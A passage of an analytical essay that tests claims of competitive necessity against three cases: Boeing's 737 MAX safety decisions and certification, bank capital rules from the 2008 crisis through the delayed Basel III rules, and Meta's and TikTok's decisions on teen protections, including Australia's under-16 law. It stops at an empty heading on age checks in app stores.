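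Relying on one sensor gave Boeing very little advantage over Airbus. The 737 MAX already had a second angle-of-attack sensor, and the version of MCAS on Boeing's KC-46 military tanker used two. Boeing also couldn't have argued that Airbus would not match these safeguards, because the A320 already had three angle-of-attack sensors and a central system for cockpit alerts.

The aim of avoiding simulator training is harder to judge, because airlines did care about it. Forkner warned in 2015 that requiring it would be "unrecoverable" for some customers because there weren't enough simulators. But an airline that flew only 737s couldn't avoid simulators by buying from Airbus, since its pilots would have needed a new qualification. For Southwest, a short session in a MAX simulator would surely have been cheaper than requalifying its pilots. Airlines that already had Airbus pilots could switch more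 easily, so they put more pressure on Boeing. Boeing had also added to the pressure itself by promising Southwest a rebate.

### The price of the missing safeguards

Nobody has published what each safeguard would have cost, but Southwest's contract gives a rough price for simulator training. The table compares that price with the cost of the crashes.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Rebate on Southwest's 200 firm orders | $200 million |
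| Rebate if Southwest also used its 191 options | $391 million |
| Same rebate on all 3,600 MAX aircraft ordered by March 2017 | $3.6 billion |
| 346 deaths, valued at $10 million each | $3.5 billion |
| Cost of the crashes to Boeing by January 2020 | Nearly $19 billion |

The $3.6 billion assumes that every customer had Southwest's terms, which is an extreme case. The value per life is close to what the US Department of Transportation used at the time to assess safety rules. By that standard, the total value of the lives lost seems to have been about nine times the rebate to Southwest, though this doesn't measure what the families lost.

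Boeing could have afforded the rebate. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so a $1 million rebate would have taken about 7 or 8 percent of the profit. Southwest had 34 of the planes when regulators grounded them, and it reportedly lost $67,000 a day on each. The rebate on each plane would have equaled about fifteen days of those losses.

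These comparisons benefit from hindsight, because Boeing didn't know that two planes would crash. Spending $391 million to avoid a $19 billion loss pays off if it makes the loss at least two percentage points less likely, and a company confident in its design might have thought the risk was lower than that. Simulator sessions might also have left out MCAS failures. Relying on a single sensor is much harder to defend on cost, because using both would mainly have required software changes.

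### The case for Boeing's engineers

Nothing suggests that Boeing's engineers thought the plane would crash. They assumed that pilots would quickly recognize an MCAS failure as a runaway stabilizer, which they already had a procedure for. After a test flight in June 2016, one engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague didn't think so, but noted that a pilot who fought the system could end up with the stabilizer far out of position. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the House committee that when he approved the more powerful MCAS, he didn't know that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had failed to counter it in the simulator. If so, he approved it in good faith, but without facts that other people at Boeing had.

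The rules also allowed much of the design. A draft FAA review from February 2019 found no violations in how Boeing had certified MCAS, and Boeing had no legal duty to report the ten-second test. An international panel of regulators concluded that the FAA had followed its process for modified aircraft, but that the process didn't adequately examine how the changes worked together. Experts told a committee set up by the Transportation Secretary that certifying the MAX as a new aircraft wouldn't have made it safer. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the plane called that conclusion "utterly incorrect."

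House Republicans dismissed the committee's report as partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. American and French investigators agreed that MCAS helped cause the Ethiopian crash, but they thought Ethiopian investigators paid too little attention to the crew's actions in their final report. These points make Boeing's reliance on one sensor easier to understand, but they do little to excuse keeping MCAS out of the manual.

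### Letting manufacturers check their own planes

Boeing never publicly said that competition from Airbus forced it to use one sensor, but the argument from competitive necessity came up more openly in a debate about who should certify new aircraft. For more than fifty years, the FAA has let manufacturers' employees do some of the certification work on its behalf. Other countries do the same, because manufacturers know their products well and regulators have limited staff.

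In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 24 engineers for about 1,500 company employees with delegated authority. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had experienced "undue pressure."

Claims Journal (2019) reports that Boeing and other manufacturers lobbied for more delegation by complaining that slow approvals put American companies at a disadvantage. The New York Times' *Before Deadly Crashes, Boeing Pushed for Law That Undercut Oversight* (2019) describes a few paragraphs in a 2018 law as one of Boeing's biggest lobbying successes. According to International Business Times, the lobbyists had argued that the FAA's inefficiency threatened Boeing's ability to compete with Airbus. Doug Anderson, a former FAA lawyer quoted in Understanding Society's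 *Regulatory delegation at the FAA* (2019), said that the law "mandated regulatory capture." The law can't have caused the MAX's flaws, because the FAA had certified the plane 19 months earlier.

Slow approvals may well have cost Boeing money, but Congress could have paid for more FAA engineers, as it had used company fees to pay for more drug reviewers in 1992. That would have sped up approvals without handing more of the work to the companies under review.

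After the crashes, Congress tightened oversight of aircraft certification with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on December 27, 2020, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. Manufacturers now have to tell the FAA about any system that can change a plane's flight path without a command from the crew. The FAA must approve the individual manufacturer employees who act on its behalf, and managers who interfere with them face penalties. Before the agency delegates checks on critical new systems, it has to review the assumptions about how pilots will react.

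The act also set a two-year deadline, after which the FAA could no longer certify airliners without modern cockpit alerts. Two more versions of the MAX were going to miss it, and Boeing said it might cancel one of them. In December 2022 Congress exempted both, provided that Boeing added other safety improvements to the MAX fleet.

### The criminal case

In January 2021 the government charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, but agreed to drop the case after three years if the company met certain conditions. The agreement, *United States v. The Boeing Company* (Justice Department, 2021), says that two of Boeing's technical pilots deceived the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need. Boeing admitted that they had misled the group about the range of speeds at which MCAS could operate.

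Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion. PubKGroup breaks this down into $1.77 billion for airlines, $500 million for the victims' families and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million. The penalty was less than the $391 million that simulator training might have cost Boeing in rebates to Southwest, so it was a far weaker deterrent than Boeing's commercial losses. Inside Defense reported that Boeing stressed the agreement was based on the conduct of two former employees. A jury acquitted one of them, Forkner, of fraud in 2022.

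In May 2024 the government told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate program to prevent and detect fraud, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Boeing Company*. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. The two sides reached another deal in May 2025, under which Boeing would pay or invest more than $1.1 billion, including another $445 million for the families, and the government would drop the charge, according to PBS News' *DOJ reaches deal to allow Boeing to avoid prosecution*.

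The judge dismissed the case in November 2025 at the government's request, although he disagreed with the decision. Wicho (2025) writes in *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio* that Boeing has probably escaped trial for good. Civil cases have continued, and a federal jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer who died in the Ethiopian crash, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*.

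### How airlines share safety data

American airlines compete hard on fares and routes, but they often say they don't compete on safety. Since 2007 many of them have pooled data through a program called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing. It combines readings from flight recorders with voluntary reports from pilots and other staff. MITRE, a nonprofit organization, removes identifying details and analyzes the data. If an airline notices that its planes often approach a certain airport too steeply, it can find out whether others have the same problem. The FAA doesn't use the pooled data to punish anyone.

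The airlines have good reasons to take part. A crash at one airline can frighten passengers away from the others and lead to new rules for all of them, and anonymity makes it hard for rivals to use an airline's data against it in advertising. An airline probably gains from sharing even if a few competitors stay out, so it faces little competitive pressure not to share. The Senate Commerce Committee cites an FAA figure that American commercial aviation fatalities per 100 million passengers fell by 95 percent in the 20 years before 2018. Data sharing can't explain the whole decline, because better equipment and training also contributed.

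An alert was supposed to tell 737 MAX pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but it didn't work on more than 80 percent of the planes. Boeing discovered this in August 2017 and decided to wait until 2020 to fix it. The House committee found that Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it, and that it had delivered about 200 planes without a working alert by the time of the Lion Air crash.

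But collecting data doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found that the FAA already had data showing 85 earlier close calls between helicopters and airliners there, but had not moved the helicopter route.

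## Finance: risk-taking before 2008 and the Basel capital rules

Unlike airlines, which gain few passengers by cutting safety, banks can win a lot of business by taking more risk, and years may pass before anyone sees the harm. Bankers have long complained that they can't be careful unless their competitors are too, and the governments that regulate them now make the same complaint about other governments.

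### What bank capital does

A bank funds its loans with borrowed money, including deposits, and with capital, which is its shareholders' money. Losses come out of capital first. The table compares two banks that each lend $100 at 5 percent interest and borrow at 4.5 percent.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | $100 | $100 |
| Borrowed money | $90 | $96 |
| Capital | $10 | $4 |
| Profit in a good year | $0.95 | $0.68 |
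| Profit as a share of capital | 9.5% | 17% |
| Capital left after losing $5 in a bad year | $5 | −$1 |

Bank B earns far more on each dollar of its shareholders' money in a good year, but a $5 loss leaves it with $95 of loans and $96 of debt, so it fails. Until then, it can undercut Bank A. By lending at 4.7 percent, it would make $0.38, still a 9.5 percent return on its capital. In principle, lenders should narrow the gap by charging Bank A less because it is safer. But depositors with government insurance have little reason to care how safe their bank is, and other lenders may expect the government to rescue a large bank. Since the public pays for part of a failure, governments set minimum capital requirements.

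### Citigroup and the credit boom

Chuck Prince was the chief executive of Citigroup, then the largest American bank. In July 2007 he told the *Financial Times* that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance," and said Citigroup was still dancing. In October the bank reported a 57 percent drop in quarterly profit, and Prince lost his job in November after $11 billion in new writedowns, according to CNN Money. By the end of the crisis the US government owned a third of the company.

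Prince seems to have wanted regulators to intervene. Henry Paulson, then Treasury Secretary, recalled in his memoir *On the Brink* that Prince asked at a dinner in June 2007 whether officials could order banks not to take such risks.

Prince explained at a 2010 hearing that his remark about dancing concerned loans to private-equity firms for buying companies (Credit Writedowns, *Citigroup's Chuck Prince confirms that risky behaviour drives out prudent*). Banks competed so hard to lend to these firms that they offered very loose terms. A commissioner at the hearing compared Prince to a lemming. In an interview transcribed in the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Charles Prince* (2010), he argued that one bank could not leave the business on its own and return later, because its bankers would have gone elsewhere.

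Prince's account fits a genuine dilemma fairly well. He said that Citigroup had to follow its rivals, and he apparently preferred a rule that would stop them all. He also asked for such a rule privately, over dinner. That is better evidence that he wanted one than public praise would be, but it didn't commit Citigroup to anything. A bank that badly wanted a limit could have proposed one in writing, with numbers. In 2013, American regulators issued guidance that discouraged banks from arranging loans that left a company with debts above six times its annual earnings. So a common rule for banks was feasible, although economists at the New York Fed later found that some of the lending moved to firms the guidance didn't cover.

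Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to find out what caused the crisis, and in 2011 six of its ten members concluded that the crisis could have been avoided. They blamed reckless risk-taking, too little capital and heavy short-term borrowing, among other things. By one measure, some investment banks had only $1 of capital for every $40 of assets, so a fall of less than 3 percent in the value of those assets could wipe them out. The majority also found that regulators had the power to act, and that the New York Fed and others could have restrained Citigroup but didn't. It found that the financial industry had helped to weaken the rules, spending $2.7 billion on federal lobbying from 1999 to 2008.

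A bigger problem for Prince's defense is that buyout loans hurt Citigroup much less than mortgages did. In the third quarter of 2007 it wrote off about $1.4 billion on buyout loans, and in the fourth it wrote off about $18 billion on securities and loans linked to subprime mortgages (those made to borrowers with poor credit). Prince hadn't known how much of this risk his bankers were taking. He told the Commission that $40 billion of top-rated securities on a $2 trillion balance sheet would not have caught his attention, HousingWire reported. A chief executive can't have decided that competition made a risk necessary if he didn't know the bank was taking it. His bankers may have felt competitive pressure, but in that case Citigroup needed better internal controls, whatever its rivals were doing.

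### How the more careful banks fared

Some banks were less leveraged than Citigroup. According to the Commission, Wells Fargo generally had $16 or $17 of assets for each dollar of capital before the crisis, and JPMorgan Chase had $20 to $22. Citigroup had $32 at the end of 2007, or $48 including the assets it still kept off its balance sheet, partly to hold down its capital requirements.

JPMorgan began cutting its exposure to subprime mortgages in late 2006. In 2008 it made a profit of $5.6 billion, while Citigroup lost $27.7 billion. JPMorgan took over Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual's banking business that year. Wells Fargo also stayed profitable in 2008 and bought Wachovia, a larger bank.

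These results don't entirely refute Prince. JPMorgan remained a major lender for buyouts, so it never tested his claim that a bank couldn't withdraw from that business. It and Wells Fargo each received $25 billion of government capital in October 2008, although officials had pressed the largest banks to accept the money together. JPMorgan's timing was also good, since a bank that had pulled out of mortgages in 2004 would have seen its rivals earn large profits for three years.

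The competitive pressure to take more risk could be real. Fannie Mae, the government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders, lost business to Wall Street when it kept to stricter standards. The New York Times (2008) reported that the head of Countrywide, Fannie's largest supplier, threatened to sell loans elsewhere unless Fannie took riskier ones. Fannie gave in, and the government had to take it over in September 2008. So a company can be right that it will lose customers by being cautious and still do worse by giving up caution.

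The managers may have had a stronger reason to follow rivals than the company did. Managers who take less risk lose fees, staff and bonuses immediately, but the benefit comes only when the boom ends, by which time they may have left. John Maynard Keynes remarked in 1931 that a "sound" banker is one who is ruined in a conventional way along with everyone else, so that nobody can blame him. Shareholders and the public have no such reason to prefer that banks fail together. The board could have reduced the pressure on its own by delaying bonuses until the loans had proved sound.

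Prince also never claimed that the public needed Citigroup to take these risks. Even if rivals had made every loan Citigroup turned down, a sounder Citigroup would probably have needed less than the $45 billion the government put into it.

### The 1988 Basel accord

In the 1980s, a complaint about less careful rivals led to a stricter rule. Mexico announced in 1982 that it could not pay its debts, and other Latin American countries soon had the same trouble. The nine largest American banks had lent Mexico, Argentina and Brazil the equivalent of 140 percent of the banks' capital, according to the Cato Institute, so losing about 71 percent of that money would have wiped out their capital. In 1983 Congress told regulators to raise capital requirements and to press other countries to do the same.

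American bankers objected that higher requirements would make them lose business to foreign competitors, especially Japanese banks. Japanese banks held very little capital by American standards, and cheap funding had helped them capture more than a third of international lending. The Federal Reserve and the Bank of England negotiated a common standard and published it in January 1987, although American regulators could have used foreign competition as a reason to leave their own banks alone.

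An agreement between only the United States and Britain was worthwhile because New York and London were the main centers of international banking. Foreign banks needed offices in both cities and had reason to fear that the two governments would eventually apply the standard to them. In Schelling's terms, *k* was much smaller than *n*. Japan reached an agreement with the two countries later in 1987. The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from twelve countries, published a draft that December and adopted the accord in July 1988.

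Under the accord, a bank needed capital worth at least 8 percent of its risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. An ordinary business loan counted in full, a home mortgage counted for half, and a loan to the government of a rich country typically counted for nothing. A bank therefore needed $8 of capital for every $100 of business loans and $4 for every $100 of mortgages. *International Banking*, a report by the congressional audit office (GAO), found that banks had already raised their capital and that countries with very different financial systems could carry out such an agreement. Regulators stressed to the auditors that 8 percent was only a minimum.

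Some scholars think the accord mainly served to raise rivals' costs. The political scientists Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argued in 1998 that American politicians imposed costs on Japanese banks to satisfy voters angry about the debt crisis without hurting American banks. *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks* (1996) likewise says that safety was the stated purpose and removing Japan's advantage the hidden one. But it found that the accord failed to remove that advantage. Shareholders of Japanese banks gained 31.63 percent, while shareholders of other banks neither gained nor lost significantly.

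One likely reason is that Japan had won a concession letting its banks count 45 percent of the unrealized gains on their shareholdings as capital. Japanese share prices were soaring in 1988, but much of that capital vanished when the market crashed after 1989. Share prices reflect what investors expected at the time, so they can't establish how the accord eventually affected Japanese banks or what the negotiators wanted.

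Even a selfish motive wouldn't make the argument for the accord a pretext, because American regulators wanted a rule that bound their own banks as well as foreign ones. Average capital at large banks in the main industrial countries rose from 9.3 percent of risk-weighted assets in 1988 to 11.2 percent in 1996, although some of the increase might have happened without the accord. Banks also learned to use gaps in the rule, as Citigroup later did with its off-balance-sheet assets.

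### The final Basel III rules

The Basel Committee responded to the 2008 crisis with a much stricter set of standards, Basel III, and agreed on the last part in 2017. The capital requirement for trading in shares, bonds and derivatives has been the hardest to put into practice. Banks can calculate it with a standard formula or, if supervisors approve, with their own models. An "output floor" keeps a bank's models from reducing its total requirement too far below what the standard formulas would give.

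The Committee's members agreed to apply the trading rules from January 2022, then postponed this to 2023 because of the pandemic. Canada and Japan had adopted them by mid-2024, but the United States had not. In 2023 American regulators proposed a package that would have raised capital requirements for the affected banks by 16 percent, and a 2024 revision would have raised them by 9 percent for the largest, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). Critics said a large increase would put American banks at a disadvantage to foreign rivals, as Bloomberg Government's *US Regulators Unveil Plans to Ease Big Bank Capital Rules* reports. Regulators never adopted either version.

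Regulators in the EU and UK meanwhile delayed their own rules as they waited to see what the United States would do. In July 2024 the European Commission (2024) postponed the EU's capital rules for banks' trading by a year, to January 2026, because it expected no American rules before then. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, delayed its whole package by six months in September 2024. In January 2025 it added another year, until January 2027, citing uncertainty about American plans and "competitiveness and growth considerations." The government had been pressing regulators to promote growth. Sam Woods, who ran the PRA, had warned earlier that month against joining a "race to the bottom," according to Zawya's *BoE delays Basel bank capital rules by one year*.

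In June 2025 the European Commission (2025) postponed the trading rules a second time, citing delays elsewhere. The new date, January 2027, was the latest that EU law allowed. White and Tabahriti reported that the UK then delayed the part of the rules that covers banks' own models until 2028, while it waited to see what the United States and others would do.

The American proposal finally came on March 19, 2026, and would lower capital requirements. According to staff figures in the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026), requirements for the largest banks would fall by 2.4 percent, or by 4.8 percent when combined with changes to the Fed's stress tests. With the combined cut, a bank that now needs $10 of capital would need $9.52.

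In June the EU responded with the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026), which would let any bank whose capital requirement rises under the new trading rules scale it back down for three years. For example, a bank whose requirement for trading rose from €10 billion to €12 billion could multiply the new figure by 0.83 to bring it back to about €10 billion. For banks that use this option, the rules would not raise capital requirements until 2030, eight years after the original date.

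| | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU | Other Basel III rules in force since January 2025; trading rules due in January 2027, with the proposed discount until the end of 2029 |
| UK | Final rules take effect in January 2027, except own models for trading, due in 2028; full implementation by 2030 |
| US | Vote on the final rules expected in December 2026 |

The European Parliament and the Council were still reviewing the discount in August (*3rd FRTB DA Technical issues and Supervisory Benchmarking*, 2026). The UK published its final rules in January (Regulation Tomorrow, *Implementation of Basel 3.1*, 2026). But by September the PRA was struggling to keep up with the Fed's changes on trading models, according to Wilkes's *PRA struggles to follow Fed's FRTB modelling moves* (2026). On December 1 Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected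 the Fed to vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026).

### Whether the American cuts depend on rivals

The Fed relies little on the argument from competitive necessity. In her *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals* (2026), Bowman argued mainly that parts of the old rules required more capital than the risks justified, which would be a reason to change them whatever other countries did. She also mentioned that excessive requirements harm banks' competitiveness, but pointed out that the proposal's most significant departure from Basel, a ban on using banks' own models for credit risk, makes American rules stricter. Fed staff told the board that the cuts would increase the chance of bank failures and crises only by an "immaterial" amount.

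Michael Barr, a Fed governor, voted against the proposals. In his *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr* (2026), he counts more than 20 material ways in which they are weaker than Basel III. He said that the proposals and an earlier change to another capital rule would together reduce requirements for the most systemically important banks by 6 percent, or $60 billion. Kress also argues in *Courting Crisis* (2026) that the proposals would substantially weaken the rules for the largest banks.

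Bowman's claim that strict rules push lending toward less regulated firms is closer to a public necessity. It is a replacement claim in which nonbank lenders are the less careful rivals. Events after the 2013 guidance on buyout loans give it some support, but assessing it requires an estimate of how much lending would move and how much riskier that lending would become. Some of the capital cuts have little to do with ordinary lending. Barr objected that the proposal drops the output floor for trading and turns the standard formula into a cap on the capital a bank's models can require. He feared that other countries would copy this.

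### How regulators become claimants

A national regulator can solve the banks' dilemma by holding every bank in the country to the same rules. No one can do this across countries, because the Basel Committee can't enforce its standards. Each government has to write the standards into its own law, so it can gain business for its banks by being laxer than other governments.

Suppose a trade needs $4 million of capital under European rules and $3 million under American ones, and shareholders expect a 10 percent annual return. The European bank must earn $400,000 a year on the trade, while the American bank needs only $300,000 and can offer the client a better price. The European bank complains to its regulator, which then repeats the argument publicly as its own. Politicians may also judge the regulator partly on growth. Since 2023, British law has required the Prudential Regulation Authority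 to consider the competitiveness of the UK economy, including its financial firms, as a secondary objective. The costs of a banking crisis would fall partly on other countries and possibly on later officials.

The EU has a decent case that its dilemma is genuine. It put the other Basel III rules into force in January 2025, two years after the agreed date but ahead of the UK and the US. Since then it has sought relief only on trading, where banks compete across borders most easily. Its law also came close to a conditional commitment, because it specified in advance that the EU could delay the rules by at most two years and amend them temporarily for at most three, and only if other countries departed significantly from the standard.

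It is weaker on how far the relief goes. Banks qualify for the discount if their capital requirement would rise, whether or not they compete with American banks. The regulation also covers departures by other countries that are only "extremely likely," so the EU may be matching concessions that its rivals haven't made. The conditions for delay didn't lead to a firm end date either. When the two years ended, the Commission turned to the discount, and it plans to reconsider the matter in a report on the competitiveness of European banks.

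The UK's delay was more limited than it looks, because the PRA shortened the transition and kept 2030 as the date for full implementation. The Bank of England has also proposed a cut that foreign competition for trading business can't justify. Business Quarter's *Bank proposes lower capital requirements for lenders* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Bank proposed lower requirements for large lenders that mostly operate at home, and estimated that its wider reforms could free up £175 billion for lending. The proposal therefore has to be justified by its effects on lending and safety.

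Neither the EU nor the UK has shown that keeping to the original dates would have made the financial system less safe. In *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*, the European Commission says it wants European banks to be able to compete on equal terms. That is a private necessity in which the party at risk is a whole industry. Canada and Japan adopted the trading rules without waiting for the United States, although Canada later shelved planned increases in its output floor, partly because other countries were behind.

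The 1988 accord suggests a milder remedy. The EU and the UK could keep the full standard while negotiating a joint version of it, since American banks still want to trade in London and the EU. Those banks' subsidiaries there must meet local capital rules, so they have no advantage on trades booked there. The disadvantage comes from trades that clients can easily move to New York, and a regulator that says it must relax its rules to compete should be able to estimate how many there are.

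## Social media: protections for teenagers

In August 2026 Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, agreed to limit how long American teenagers can use its apps and urged TikTok and YouTube to do the same. Meta (2026) said that "we cannot do it alone," because teenagers restricted on one app move to another. This is a mild version of the argument from competitive necessity. Lawsuits have made many of Meta's internal discussions public, so outsiders can compare the argument with the reasons its staff gave for rejecting similar protections years earlier. Those discussions were mostly about growth and only occasionally about rivals.

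### Three decisions at Instagram

The first large disclosure came in 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave internal research to journalists and regulators. A more detailed account appears in *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief by school districts suing Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube. The districts' lawyers chose its quotations to persuade a judge that the case should go to trial, so they had no reason to include documents that favored Meta.

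In late 2019 a Meta researcher interviewed Instagram users in Los Angeles, and nearly all thought young users should start with private accounts. The researcher recommended this for all teenagers, along with limits on tags, mentions and group messages from strangers. Instagram's growth team estimated that the app would lose 1.5 million monthly active teenagers a year if it made their accounts private by default. In April 2020 Meta told its researchers it would not change the defaults, although the change would have prevented 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in direct messages.

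When the proposal came back that August, the policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams all recommended launching it. Only the growth team opposed it, forecasting that 2.2 percent fewer teenagers would use the app daily after five years. The districts' brief attributes the decision not to launch to Meta's leadership as a whole.

Instagram introduced a weaker version in 2021. New users under 16 saw a screen with the private option already selected, but they could choose a public account instead. Teenagers who already had accounts were not covered until the end of 2024. Meta also announced in 2021 that it would stop adults from messaging teenagers who didn't follow them, but in February 2022 it found that half of all message requests to teenagers still came from adults.

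The second decision was whether to hide the number of likes under each post. In 2019 Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, announced a test of the change, and Meta's researchers found that hiding likes made users significantly less likely to feel worse about themselves. It also reduced advertising revenue by 1 percent and time spent on the app by 0.29 percent. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was unconvinced that a full launch would be positive, and Meta shelved the plan.

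The third concerned filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. Meta banned them temporarily in October 2019 and consulted 18 experts, most of whom recommended making the ban permanent. Zuckerberg lifted the ban in May 2020 but kept Instagram from promoting the filters. One executive objected in an email that mentioned a teenage daughter who had been hospitalized partly for body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with imagined flaws in one's appearance.

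| Safeguard | Loss Meta predicted or measured | Decision in 2020 | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private accounts by default | 2.2% of daily teenage users after five years | Rejected | New users under 16 in 2021, all teenagers by the end of 2024 |
| Hidden like counts | 1% of ad revenue, 0.29% of time spent | Shelved | Optional from 2021, default for US teenagers under the 2026 settlement |
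| Ban on cosmetic-surgery filters | "Negative growth impact", with no figure given | Lifted | Meta now blocks teenagers from using them |

It isn't known whether private accounts drove as many teenagers away from Instagram as the growth team predicted, and the deadline for gathering evidence kept the districts from investigating how well the 2024 change worked. Meta's revenue was $201 billion in 2025, according to Gulf News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026), so the change didn't cripple the company. But total revenue doesn't measure teenage use.

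Meta often made a protection optional when turning it on by default would have reduced use of its apps. It launched Take a Break, which reminds people to stop scrolling, as an option after managers prevented the responsible team from testing it as a default. Staff had proposed ways to silence notifications at night since 2017, but Meta didn't launch Quiet Mode until 2023, also as an option. According to the districts' brief, 0.45 percent of users adopted Take a Break and 0.26 percent adopted Quiet Mode. The Australian broadcaster SBS reported much higher figures, 1.8 and 8.7 percent, from documents shown to jurors in 2026. The two sets may cover different users or periods, but in both, fewer than one in ten users adopted each feature.

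TikTok seems to have made similar choices. In 2024, NPR reported from poorly redacted Kentucky court documents that TikTok's 60-minute limit for teenagers had reduced their average daily use from about 108.5 minutes to 107. Teenagers could continue past the limit by entering a passcode.

### Growth or rivals?

If Meta rejected these safeguards because of its rivals, it should have been willing to adopt them if its rivals did too. For private accounts, that is doubtful. One employee wrote that people who started with a private account "just use the platform a lot less." Presumably they made fewer connections with strangers, and would have done so even if TikTok and Snapchat had adopted the same default. A company in that position may prefer that nobody adopt it, which is deadlock. Some of the lost time would have gone to competitors, but the districts quote no estimate of how much.

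TikTok acted before Instagram. It switched off direct messages for users under 16 in April 2020, the same month that Meta decided against new defaults, and made the accounts of 13- to 15-year-olds private in January 2021. So Meta couldn't have argued in 2021 that its fastest-growing rival refused to match the safeguard.

Meta would have had even more trouble showing a public necessity. If the forecast was right, 22 of every 1,000 teenagers who used Instagram daily would have left, and the other 978 would have stayed and been better protected. Teenagers as a group would have ended up less safe only if each one who left suffered about 44 times as much extra harm elsewhere as the protections spared each one who stayed.

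Competition played a clearer part in the decision about filters. An internal document listed "competitiveness/growth" as a key consideration and warned that people might go elsewhere, and a witness testified that a ban would have felt like a competitive loss. The worry is plausible, because a teenager who wants a filter can easily get it from another app. But Meta could have kept the ban for teenagers and lifted it for adults, which is roughly its policy now. The documents quoted on this decision don't mention asking rivals or lawmakers for a common ban.

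The argument is strongest for time limits, because a teenager who runs out of time on Instagram can spend the next hour on TikTok and sleep no more than before. A private account, by contrast, protects anyone who stays on Instagram, whatever TikTok does. Spangler (2026) reports in *TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat need to sign on to teen-use deal by Meta* that researchers consider Meta's new limits effective only if the other platforms adopt them too. Meta's announcement gives no figure for how many teenagers would switch, so this would have to be measured.

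### How the companies reply

Meta has said since 2021 that its critics quote its research misleadingly. According to the most famous slide from Haugen's documents, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied that this figure referred only to girls who already had such issues. It added that on 11 of the 12 problems in the study, more of the girls who struggled said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Meta dismissed the districts' brief as cherry-picked quotations and misinformed opinions.

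Meta's *Beyond the Headlines* (2026) lists protections the company introduced, including limits on messages from adults in 2021, reminders to take time away in 2023, and, in 2024, Teen Accounts, which combine several protections by default. The list is accurate, and a brief that quotes mainly refusals can't show how often Meta's leaders accepted a loss of users for the sake of safety. But the list doesn't explain why private accounts for all teenagers took until 2024.

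The companies also dispute that their products cause much harm. In *Don’t praise Meta ‘for what the court orders them to do’* (Gioino, 2026), Jess Nall, a lawyer who has long defended technology companies, says Meta has argued throughout the litigation that nobody can prove causation when teenagers use several platforms. A 2023 review by the US National Academies gives some support for caution, concluding that the research didn't show that social media changes adolescents' health at the level of the whole population.

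That uncertainty is a reasonable objection to hiding likes or limiting time. It matters much less for sexual messages from strangers, because the message itself is the harm. Some of the districts' numbers still call for caution. The districts multiply 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day by 365 to get 1.9 billion a year "between adults and minors," but when they first gave the daily figure, they didn't say that all of those interactions involved adults.

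### Australia's minimum age

A rule that applies to competitors alike is a good test of whether a company objects to a safeguard or only to adopting it alone. One took effect in Australia on December 10, 2025. It requires major platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts. Companies risk fines of up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty.

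The government and the main opposition party both supported the law, as did most Australians in polls. Supporters argued that individual parents couldn't keep their children off social media when all their children's friends were on it, so families also had a collective action problem. In 2024, more than 140 academics and other experts signed an open letter that called a ban too blunt. Critics warned that it would isolate vulnerable teenagers, require intrusive age checks and push children toward less supervised services.

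The platforms opposed the law too. Meta wanted Parliament to wait for the results of a trial of age-checking technology. YouTube pointed out that children could still watch videos without an account but would lose the parental controls that come with one. Reddit challenged the law in Australia's High Court. These objections don't establish a pretext, because losing every user under 16 is a much greater sacrifice than making their accounts private. A company could sincerely want a common rule on privacy and still oppose this law.

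The platforms' response to the government's original plan to exempt YouTube is more informative. Meta, TikTok and Snap all objected, and TikTok compared the plan to banning the sale of soft drinks to children but exempting Coca-Cola. The government dropped the exemption in July 2025. The objections show that the companies cared a great deal about whether the rule covered their rivals, but not that any of them wanted the rule, because a company that hates a rule will still want it to apply to its competitors.

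The early data mainly concern compliance. In January 2026 the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Meta had reported closing nearly 550,000 of them. These numbers don't measure how many children stopped using social media, because one child may have accounts on several platforms and can open new ones with a false age. They also don't measure changes in children's sleep or happiness.

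A California law from 2022 is a closer match to the safeguard that Meta rejected. It would have made highly private settings the default for children on online services they were likely to use. NetChoice, a trade group whose members included Meta, Google and TikTok, sued and won an injunction in 2023, mostly on free speech grounds. The law would also have made companies assess whether their content might harm children, which raised serious constitutional questions. But a company that had rejected private accounts only because of its rivals should have wanted the rule on default settings to survive, and could have said so publicly while opposing the rest.

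### Age checks in app stores

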